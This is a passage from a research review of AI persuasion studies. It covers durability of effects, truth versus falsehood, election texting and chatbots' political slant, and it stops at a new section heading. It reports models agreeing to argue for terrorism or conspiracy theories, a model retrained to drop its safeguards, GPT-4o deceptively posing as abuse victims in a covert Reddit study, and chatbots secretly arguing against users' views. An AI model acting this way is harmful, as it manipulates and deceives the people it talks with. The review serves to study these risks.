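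Chen and colleagues gave models the same instruction to rely on facts and found no overall benefit, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The instruction helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, while those that urged the listener to do something, such as sign a petition, were associated with larger changes. The urging may not have caused those changes, since a model may suggest a petition because the listener is already coming round. The chatbots also wrote only about 100 words per turn, so the study doesn't test what happens when a model writes three times as much. The volume of information is still the best explanation of why models are more persuasive than experts who type, but telling a model to cite more evidence will not always make it more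 convincing.

### Donations, and opinions months later

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The money was real, but the bonus was small and participants had only just received it.

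In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people rated the same proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 15% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans' effect therefore remained. The effect on donations had disappeared about four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1 bonus.

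Two of the 2025 studies contacted people again after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, and in the American election study, about a third remained. These results suggest that most of the effect on political opinions fades within weeks and that the rest keeps shrinking.

The remaining effect isn't trivial. The campaign advertisements Hewitt and colleagues studied moved people by about 1 to 2 points immediately after viewing, so a 14-minute conversation with an AI may have about as much effect after several months as an advertisement has immediately. The scales differ, though, since one study measured views on policy and the other measured support for a candidate. Anyone trying to change an election with one early conversation per voter would still lose most of the benefit by polling day. Barnes's answer was that people would keep returning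 to the same chatbot, but none of these experiments tested repeated conversations on one subject over months.

### Whether truth has an advantage

Wei Dai feared a machine that could argue convincingly for any conclusion. Such a machine would be less harmful if true conclusions were much easier to argue for than false ones, because it would then help honest users more than liars.

In their 2025 experiments on policy, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

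Lying doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims. Listeners hardly noticed the errors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener felt lied to. People can't judge reasons properly if the facts are false, so some of what these studies count as persuasion is manipulation by the definitions used here.

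Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared truth and falsehood directly. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
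|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, truth has no persuasive advantage on average. Participants even rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

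Requiring accuracy made a large difference. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't promote the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. When it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard version's. This is consistent with the finding that invented facts were no help on policy, because there is plenty of true evidence for both sides of an argument about taxes, but little for the claim that the moon landing was faked.

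The accurate version still moved people towards conspiracy theories by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A rule against false statements would not prevent this. David Rand, who worked on these studies and on the 2025 ones in *Nature* and *Science*, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

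Truth did better on some other measures. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Hearing the case against also made people much less willing to post in support of the theory, whereas hearing the case for it made little difference. When a second chatbot corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started. But that correction came at once, from a source that told people they had been deceived, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never be corrected.

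Persuasiveness is also a poor guide to sound reasoning. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on 192 debates among nine AI systems and 13 students. Readers ranked all nine systems above every student. When a program judged the same debates by formal rules of argument, such as whether a speaker had to withdraw a claim, the systems did much worse and the students were competitive. The ranking means little, because the students were computer science undergraduates and the models dated from 2024 and 2025, but the gap between the two ways of judging is informative.

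### Whether models agree to argue for harm

A persuasive model is less dangerous if it refuses to argue for terrorism or murder. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse such requests in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a study for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They asked models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should abduct people for ransom. Another model judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade.

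Many models complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk the user into joining the Islamic State. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused 10 to 40% of requests on plainly harmful subjects, but almost never refused after the researchers retrained it to ignore its safeguards. The researchers told Google about the results, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 agreed to argue for extreme acts less often, by more than 50 percentage points.

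No human took part, so the test can't show whether anyone would have been convinced. It measures something developers can change, as OpenAI's models illustrate. In Costello and colleagues' studies, the standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations when told to. The later GPT-5.2 did so in 21% and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief in it fell by 14 points. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88 to 97% of conversations. Safeguards like GPT-5.2's protect people who use a company's own chatbot, but not people who encounter a model that someone has retrained.

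### Conditions outside the laboratory

The researchers paid participants in these experiments, about £12 an hour in 2026, which gave them a reason to engage. Money may not have been the only reason they stayed, since participants in the 2025 British experiments could collect their fee after two turns and went on for seven on average. But they had signed up for research, and many voters would never open the chat. Studies in everyday settings, such as an eight-week field experiment and a study on the forum site Reddit, are needed to test whether people listen when nobody pays them.

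The conversations were also in text, which favors a model that writes 294 words in under a second. In speech, a person and a model would both talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so the model would lose much of its advantage in volume. A human might also be more persuasive in person, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found video only slightly more persuasive than text.

The persuader and the listener were strangers. A friend, a family doctor or a chatbot that someone has relied on for years might be much more persuasive than a champion debater. Nobody argued the other side at the same time, as a rival campaign would.

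Apart from the donations, nearly all the results are self-reports of what people think or would do. Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but that can hardly explain a difference that was still there months later. It is harder to know how many of the people who changed a rating would change a vote.

Persuasion in ordinary life also involves more than a single argument about a single proposal. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines it to include building relationships, capturing attention and changing what a whole society regards as common knowledge. Linch thinks people understand AI's abilities in this broader sense of persuasion much less well than its abilities in hacking or mathematics. A champion debater may be the wrong human comparison for most of these tasks, and a 14-minute chat is too short to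 test them.

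## What persuasion achieves outside experiments

In the experiments that found large effects, people signed up, opened a chat and heard a model argue its case. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave people a chatbot for eight weeks and let the subject come up by itself. Kalla, who also ran the canvassing experiments with Broockman, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three arms:

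- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose, without revealing that it was doing so;
- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade the user.

One open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden argument, which moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 21 percentage points for the conversation and 1 for the hidden argument. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, 0.36 is about 11 points, close to what the survey experiments found. Kalla's participants were therefore no harder to persuade than other people. They just didn't hear much persuasion while using the chatbot for their own purposes.

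### Why the hidden arguments did so little

This is probably partly because many people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Someone who asked only about recipes and homework heard no argument but still counts in the average. If one participant in five raised the policy, an average of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.17 among those who did, about half the effect of the open conversation.

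Persuasion also seems to be weaker when it is hidden. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored product even though the researchers had labelled the sponsored products and told participants that the chatbot would promote them. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share was 40.7%. A chatbot that has to seem neutral can't openly recommend one product and list the reasons to choose it.

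Those reasons matter a great deal. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that argues against conspiracy theories. A version that could not use evidence and reasoned counterargument lowered belief by 3.8 points, while one that could use them lowered it by about 10. Announcing the intent to persuade did not weaken the effect, nor did halving the length of the AI's replies. People apparently don't mind knowing that a chatbot wants to change their minds, so a persuader who hides this intent gives up good arguments for little benefit.

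### What the eight weeks leave open

The hidden effect may be zero, or two or three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36. If the arms were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of the two would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views could narrow that to about 0.05.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users to engage with open attempts to persuade them. The experiment is the most direct evidence so far against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change its users' politics. But it covered only one policy, and the chatbot always argued against what the user already thought. It might be easier to push people further in the direction they already lean, or to shape their opinion of a local candidate they have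 never heard of. The chatbot also didn't bring up the policy itself, but a company could build one that does.

Eight weeks is short compared with the years of reliance that Amodei and Barnes have in mind. If the true effect were 0.034 and it kept accumulating at the same rate without fading, it would reach 0.22 after a year. That assumption is generous because most persuasive effects that researchers have followed up faded. Even a small effect can involve many people, since one percentage point of 100 million users is a million people.

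### Advertisements and text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns had strong reasons to use persuasive AI in the midterm elections of November 2026. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, but this implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads.

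Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, so the known AI ads made up less than 3% of it. The true share is higher because, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), researchers must have missed some AI ads. They relied on news reports, disclaimers and their own checks, and no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI. Of the 164 ads they had found by early September, 69% had no disclaimer.

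We can learn little from these figures about whether models are persuasive. The experiments that found large effects tested conversations. These ads ran on television and online, and although the pictures were made with AI, viewers couldn't ask questions or have their objections answered.

Some campaigns did try conversations, by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns give a language model approved material and let it text voters, to find out what they care about or to change their minds. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used the method, though he said he was "personally pretty against AI".

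Few voters respond when campaigns use AI to contact them. One campaign got answers from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10 to 20% of those who answered stayed in the chat for an hour or more, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). In a Wisconsin court race, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 people, or about 0.9%, responded. Even when people didn't have to answer a stranger's text, only 73 of 8,000 (about 0.9%) were willing to talk politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*.

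Companies that sell the technology are more optimistic. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, said in the WNYC public radio report *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5 to 10% of people respond and that some talk to the AI for hours. He has an interest in reporting a high number, but reply rates may also vary with whom a campaign texts and what it asks.

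### Whether AI persuasion is missing

Karthik Tadepalli infers from the midterms that AI's persuasive power in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. If it did, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it and the results would be visible. Besides the low reply rate, Tadepalli cites the election result, since Republicans paid for most of the AI ads and lost badly. If the ads had worked, the polls should have missed part of a late swing to the Republicans and so underestimated them, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

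A polling error can't show this. Polls record what people think when they answer, so they already include anyone an ad persuaded in August. Persuasion could cause a polling error only if it happened after the last poll, and its effect would then be mixed with every other source of error, such as wrong guesses about who will vote.

The likely effect of the ads is also much smaller than the error. Hewitt and colleagues use an estimate of $200 per net vote for television advertising. At that rate, $187 million would buy about 935,000 votes. If Republicans paid for 90% of the ads and Democrats for the rest, the Republicans' net gain would be about 750,000 votes, or roughly 0.7 points if 110 million people voted. Even ads twice as effective as usual would have gained them less than 1.5 points, which a four-point error in the other direction could easily hide.

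Comparing one party's spending with its results is no better as a test, because we don't know how the same candidates would have done without the ads. A party that loses by four points might otherwise have lost by five. Republicans, who bought most of the AI ads, also did a lot of ordinary advertising. They had outspent Democrats in Senate races for several weeks before mid-October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). In late October, however, 93% of the spending in Georgia and 84% in North Carolina was pro-Democratic, so a late swing to the Democrats in those two states could even mean that advertising worked.

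Tadepalli's reasoning would also imply that chatbots worked for the Democrats, since Parsi and the group in Wisconsin both used AI conversations to help the Democratic side, and the Democrats beat their polls. That inference would be bad too, because only a few campaigns used the chatbots. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, had signed up about 50 campaigns by July.

Tadepalli's explanation of the gap is more convincing than the election evidence for it. Study participants volunteer their attention, may not hold strong views, and let the AI write long, coherent paragraphs, whereas a canvasser first has to stop people from shutting the door. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views*, by the researchers who ran the large 2025 experiments, likewise notes that AI is most persuasive in long, information-dense conversations, which may be the hardest thing to get in real life.

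### A million texts

The four-factor product from the start of this report gives a rough idea of what a text campaign achieves:

1. The campaign texts 1,000,000 voters.
2. At a reply rate of 1.7%, 17,000 of them answer. If 10 to 20% of those stay for a long conversation, the AI has 1,700 to 3,400 real chances to persuade.
3. If each conversation works as well as the open one in Kalla's experiment, 21% of these people change their answer, which is about 360 to 710.
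4. If about 15% of the effect lasts for months, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 50 to 110 people still hold the new view.

Other reply rates give these results, with everything else unchanged:

| Reply rate | Replies | Long conversations | Moved at once | Still moved months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Wisconsin) | 9,000 | 900–1,800 | 190–380 | 30–60 |
| 1.7% (one midterm campaign) | 17,000 | 1,700–3,400 | 360–710 | 50–110 |
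| 5% (vendor's low figure) | 50,000 | 5,000–10,000 | 1,050–2,100 | 160–320 |
| 10% (vendor's high figure) | 100,000 | 10,000–20,000 | 2,100–4,200 | 320–630 |

Even in the best row, the texts persuade fewer than one recipient in 200. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that ordinary contact late in a general election persuades one voter in 800, or 1,250 per million. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the AI persuades a smaller share of voters than that, though a text costs far less than a visit.

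The inputs come from different studies of different people, so the product is only an illustration. The reply rate comes from an American campaign, the 21 points from participants answering a question about economic policy, and the 15% from British participants discussing other policies. People who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate and not need persuading, or they may want to complain.

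Several of the assumptions could also be too pessimistic. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, so counting only people who stay for an hour is too strict. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the AI would move about 3,600 people if it had its full effect on everyone who replied. A campaign also doesn't need the effect to last for months if it texts people shortly before they vote. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month, which would leave about 130 to 300 people still moved.

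Votes are harder to change than views on a policy. Chatbots that argued for Harris or Trump in 2024 made people feel somewhat warmer towards the candidate they opposed but seldom changed how they planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, so 21% would be much too high for a presidential race. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) did find sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. But its participants were already talking to the AI, and almost no one contacted by a text campaign gets that far.

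The calculation also leaves out the 983,000 people who don't reply, some of whom may resent the message. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to judge how campaigns contact voters. People judged the contact less favorably when it used AI, and also when it tried to persuade. If a million texts turned one recipient in a thousand against the candidate, the campaign would lose 1,000 people, more than the 360 to 710 it gained.

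### The price of a persuaded voter

Low reply rates matter less if texts are cheap to send. Suppose each text costs three cents, including the conversation that sometimes follows. A million texts would then cost $30,000, or about $40 to $85 for each of the 360 to 710 people persuaded. The cost per person who still holds the new view months later would be about $270 to $600.

The first range is close to the estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, against $100 for traditional methods. Their estimate draws on two survey experiments in which chatbots were about as persuasive as ordinary campaign material, so the saving comes from lower costs, not greater persuasiveness. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the same research also found that traditional methods currently scale better.

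With $5 million, a campaign could persuade 50,000 voters by traditional methods at $100 each, or about 67,000 with AI at $75 each. But at the rates in the worked example, persuading that many with AI would take between 94 million and 186 million texts, and no American state has that many voters. Texting the same people again wouldn't solve the problem, since those who ignored the first message would probably ignore the next.

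Newer models could lower the cost of persuading each voter, because they persuade better than the campaign material they were tested against. On one issue in the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the models' effect was about 50% larger than a campaign video's. If reaching people cost the same, that would cut the cost per persuaded voter by about a third, though it wouldn't make more people reply.

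### The covert study on Reddit

AI sometimes persuades people who haven't signed up for a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They used several anonymous accounts and didn't disclose that an AI was writing. Linch reports that the model was more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments on the same kind of question, and their ratings placed it only at about the 78th percentile.

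The study was unethical. The people on the forum had not agreed to take part in research, and the model posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some readers may have changed their minds out of respect for made-up experiences. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

Linch accepts that the study was unethical but thinks the lies make it more realistic, because anyone who used AI to seize power would lie too. That is a fair point about malicious persuaders. But because of the lies, the result reflects manipulation as well as persuasion, and nobody can tell how well the model would have done if it had described itself honestly.

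This is the best evidence against Tadepalli's claim that AI persuasion doesn't work in real-world settings, but it doesn't contradict Kalla's result. On Reddit, the model argued openly but hid that it was an AI, while people in Kalla's experiment knew they were using a chatbot but didn't know it was arguing with them. Unlike most voters who get a text from a campaign, the forum's users had also asked for counterarguments, so the model didn't have to win their attention.

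A rank of 98% also doesn't measure effect size. If most users of the forum rarely change anyone's mind, a model could beat nearly all of them and still fail most of the time.

### Between the median human and the median professional

In an October 2026 article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch weighed the experiments against the apparent lack of impact outside them. Linch uses four levels of ability, which are the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans at theirs, and systems clearly better than any human. Linch estimates that AI is between the median human and the median professional.

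Linch's estimate would be higher if it were based only on the experiments, in which models beat professional canvassers and champion debaters. But Linch, with moderate uncertainty, gives more weight to a general impression that AI persuasion achieves little outside experiments. The estimate also covers persuasion in Linch's broad sense, which goes well beyond debating.

The wide definition is a good reason for a lower estimate, because an AI that wins a 14-minute debate may be poor at making friends or drawing a crowd. The lack of visible impact is a weaker reason, since human professionals don't achieve much in general elections either. Kalla and Broockman put the average effect of late campaign contact close to zero, but this doesn't mean the canvassers were less persuasive than the median human. Low impact may mean that a persuader lacks skill, or that few people are listening. A campaign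 could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning voters to receive texts from humans, texts from an AI or no texts, then comparing how many replied and how many changed their minds.

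## Influence through everyday use of chatbots

Campaigns that use AI struggle mainly because few voters reply. Popular chatbots don't have that problem, since people open them themselves. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Matt Freear argues in *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the risk lies in this widespread adoption.

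### How many people ask about politics

Many people use chatbots, but far fewer ask them about politics. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that in February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots and about a quarter did so every day. Only 13% used them for news, but six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the share of people who get news from a chatbot each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though Press Gazette reports no rise in Britain or the United States. Just 1% call chatbots their main source of news.

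Fewer still use chatbots to choose a candidate. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026), in *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, surveyed Scots in the week before their parliamentary election. Seven per cent had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, compared with 13% of those aged 16 to 24, and 71% had never used one for anything to do with the election. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports an American poll from May 2026 in which 15% of registered voters expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 62% for Google Search. Only 9% of voters who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress expected to use a chatbot, although they were the most open to persuasion.

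Researchers can also read chatbot conversations, rather than relying on what people remember in surveys. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found that 3.9% involved politics, including questions such as how a state benefit works. Users wanted information or help with documents much more often than they gave an opinion. They had agreed to release their chats or had shared them publicly, so they may not be typical. If a billion people each had five conversations a week and 3.9% involved politics, that would still be 195 million political conversations a week.

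Some users ask chatbots how to vote. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, which said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by his own criteria (NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026)). Claude was more direct with a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the final round for mayor, advising her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). She was asking how to get an outcome she already wanted, so an experiment that measures changes in attitude would miss this kind of influence.

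### Slanted answers

Many models lean left when they answer political questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer models on political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, and used three other models to judge the answers. Most answers were neutral. The judges classed 30% of Mistral Large 3's answers as liberal and 6% as conservative, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 18% and 3%. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest share of conservative answers, at 13%, but 20% were liberal. The judges often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

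The models' political lean seems to come mostly from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues asked three models survey questions on policy before and after post-training. At first, the models were mostly near the political centre. Afterwards, all three answered much like people who call themselves strong Democrats.

But a model can lean left or right without changing its users' views. In a revised version of the study, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and most discussed them with a model for three minutes at a time. The researchers chose the models that leaned furthest left or right on each topic. When they told a model only to stay on topic, it had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points). When they told a model to argue for one side, the effect was 10.6 points larger. A short instruction therefore mattered much more than the choice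 of model.

The null result rules out a large accidental influence from one short chat, though by a rough conversion its margin of error still allows a shift of about a point. Other experiments did find effects without any instruction to persuade. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 695 American voters had five exchanges about politics with one of three models, and on average they moved towards Joe Biden. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) found that even GPT-4o's default summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions. The results may differ because of the subject, since people may have firmer views on gun control than on a historical event they barely know.

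The evidence on deliberately biased chatbots is more consistent. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans formed opinions on unfamiliar topics while talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which. The biased models influenced supporters of both parties.

People are harder to persuade when they suspect bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had received a detailed warning that the chatbot was politically biased. A company that gets caught slanting its chatbot's answers could therefore lose influence even when those answers are true.

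### Help with writing

A chatbot can also influence people who never ask for its opinion, by helping them write. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a GPT-3-based writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

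beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* describes experiments in which the assistant changed participants' attitudes more than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text. Being shown arguments they hadn't considered therefore can't alone explain the effect. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced.

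Warnings did not help, whether they came before or after the task, unlike in the chatbot experiment on economics. One possible reason is that people who accept a suggested sentence have already presented it as their own view, which they don't do by reading a chatbot's argument. Because writers mostly don't notice the influence, it is closer to manipulation than to persuasion. It could also be common, since drafting and editing are among the main political uses that Zu found. However, the participants answered the survey soon after writing, and the effect may fade, as it does after conversations.

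### Many writers, few models

If millions of people take words and ideas from the same few models, their writing may become more alike. This has already happened with vocabulary. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined 15 million biomedical abstracts and found a sudden rise in words that language models use often, such as "delves". They estimated in 2025 that at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024 had been processed with a language model. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that such words also became more common in academic talks and podcasts after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that people are adopting them in speech.

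Chatbots can make people's ideas more alike, which is a greater concern than a fashion for certain words. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, so each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but those stories were also more like one another.

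The common style may also come from one culture. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. None of this shows that people's political views are converging. Models may even make those views diverge. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics and found that the models shifted their answers towards whatever ideology the user had stated.

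### Who sets the slant

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the *system prompt* (the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation) so that Grok would give a particular answer on a political topic. Users noticed within hours because the answers were public and off topic.

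A subtler instruction, such as one to leave out some sources, is harder to spot because the answers look like any others. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They found it only because it appeared in Grok's output. An xAI manager said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed the line.

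After the incident in May, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. This helps outsiders check for slanted instructions, but it doesn't reveal slant that comes from training. Researchers can look for that by asking several models the same questions. This can show that one model differs from the rest, but a slant they all share is easy to mistake for neutrality. Badouard (2026) reports in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* that French and European regulators are developing new audit methods.

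Developers also have to decide which sources their chatbots draw on. Anchor Change describes how contracts with publishers and rules on copying websites determine what people see when they ask chatbots about elections, although most of those contracts and rules had nothing to do with elections. For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI arranged to get information on voter registration and polling places from the group Democracy Works, and live results from the Associated Press. Outsiders also try to influence the sources, for example by planting propaganda for chatbots to repeat.

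### Better informed, with errors

For many users the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or no research at all. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes trials in which 2,858 people in Britain researched immigration, climate change, criminal justice or vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount, even when the researchers told the chatbots to be persuasive. The sessions were short, but the result is evidence against the fear that switching from search to chatbots makes people less informed. It is weaker evidence about slant, because a chatbot can give a slanted answer without making false claims.

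A chatbot built for voters may have more influence. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used one reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters (*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy*, 2026).

Chatbots do worse on the details of a particular election than on climate change, perhaps because there is far more text about climate change than about a candidate for a regional parliament. The think tank Demos tested five AI services on the Scottish election and found factual errors in 34.1% of the answers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. The errors included a wrong date for election day, an invented candidate and made-up scandals. The services differed widely, though, and the average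 includes Replika, a companion app that few people would choose for research. Accuracy is improving, as States United's *AI and Elections* found for ChatGPT and Google's AI before the midterms, but both still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions about voting.

### Reach against skill

The best argument that reach matters more than persuasive skill is that reach varies much more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was less than three times as persuasive as ordinary people. But about 35 million American adults, or 13%, get news from chatbots, roughly 2,000 times the 17,000 people who might answer a million campaign texts. A developer could therefore have more influence than a campaign that uses a much more persuasive chatbot.

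Most of that advantage disappears if the shifts cancel out, fade or would have happened anyway. Suppose each of those 35 million people asks about a policy and 1% change their minds:

| Assumption | People |
|---|---|
| 1% change their minds | 350,000 |
| 60% of them move one way and 40% the other, so the net shift is a fifth | 70,000 |
| 15% of the effect remains after some months | 10,500 |
| Half of the remaining shift would have come from other media | 5,250 |

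The final figure is about one in 6,700 of the people who asked. Only the 15% comes from an experiment, and the other numbers illustrate how quickly a large total can shrink.

Some shifts in opinion probably cancel out. If models adapt to their users, a conservative and a liberal may both come away more certain of what they already thought. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI, told NPR that such users leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". That could make politics more bitter without changing who wins elections. But the shifts are unlikely to cancel out completely, because the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way.

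Whether the effect lasts depends on how often the subject comes up. Barnes expected people to return to a trusted assistant before its influence wore off, but they may return to ask about something else, as many probably did in Kalla's eight-week experiment.

Other sources could well explain any change in chatbot users' opinions. In the May poll by Caucus AI, 68% of voters expected to learn about candidates from news articles and 62% from friends, family or colleagues. People who get news from chatbots also tend to follow the news closely. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who check the news once a day. Such people have many other sources, so a chatbot may add little. But Badouard recalls a 1950s finding by the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld that the media influence most people indirectly, through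 acquaintances who follow the news and talk about it. If chatbots influence those acquaintances, the effect could spread to people who never use one.

A developer that gave a dominant chatbot the same political instruction for years could avoid much of this shrinkage. The shifts would all be in the same direction, users would keep coming back, and rival media might not carry the same message. Grok was poorly suited to this, since Gottfried and colleagues found that at most about one in ten American adults use it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

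## What propaganda and force achieved in the past

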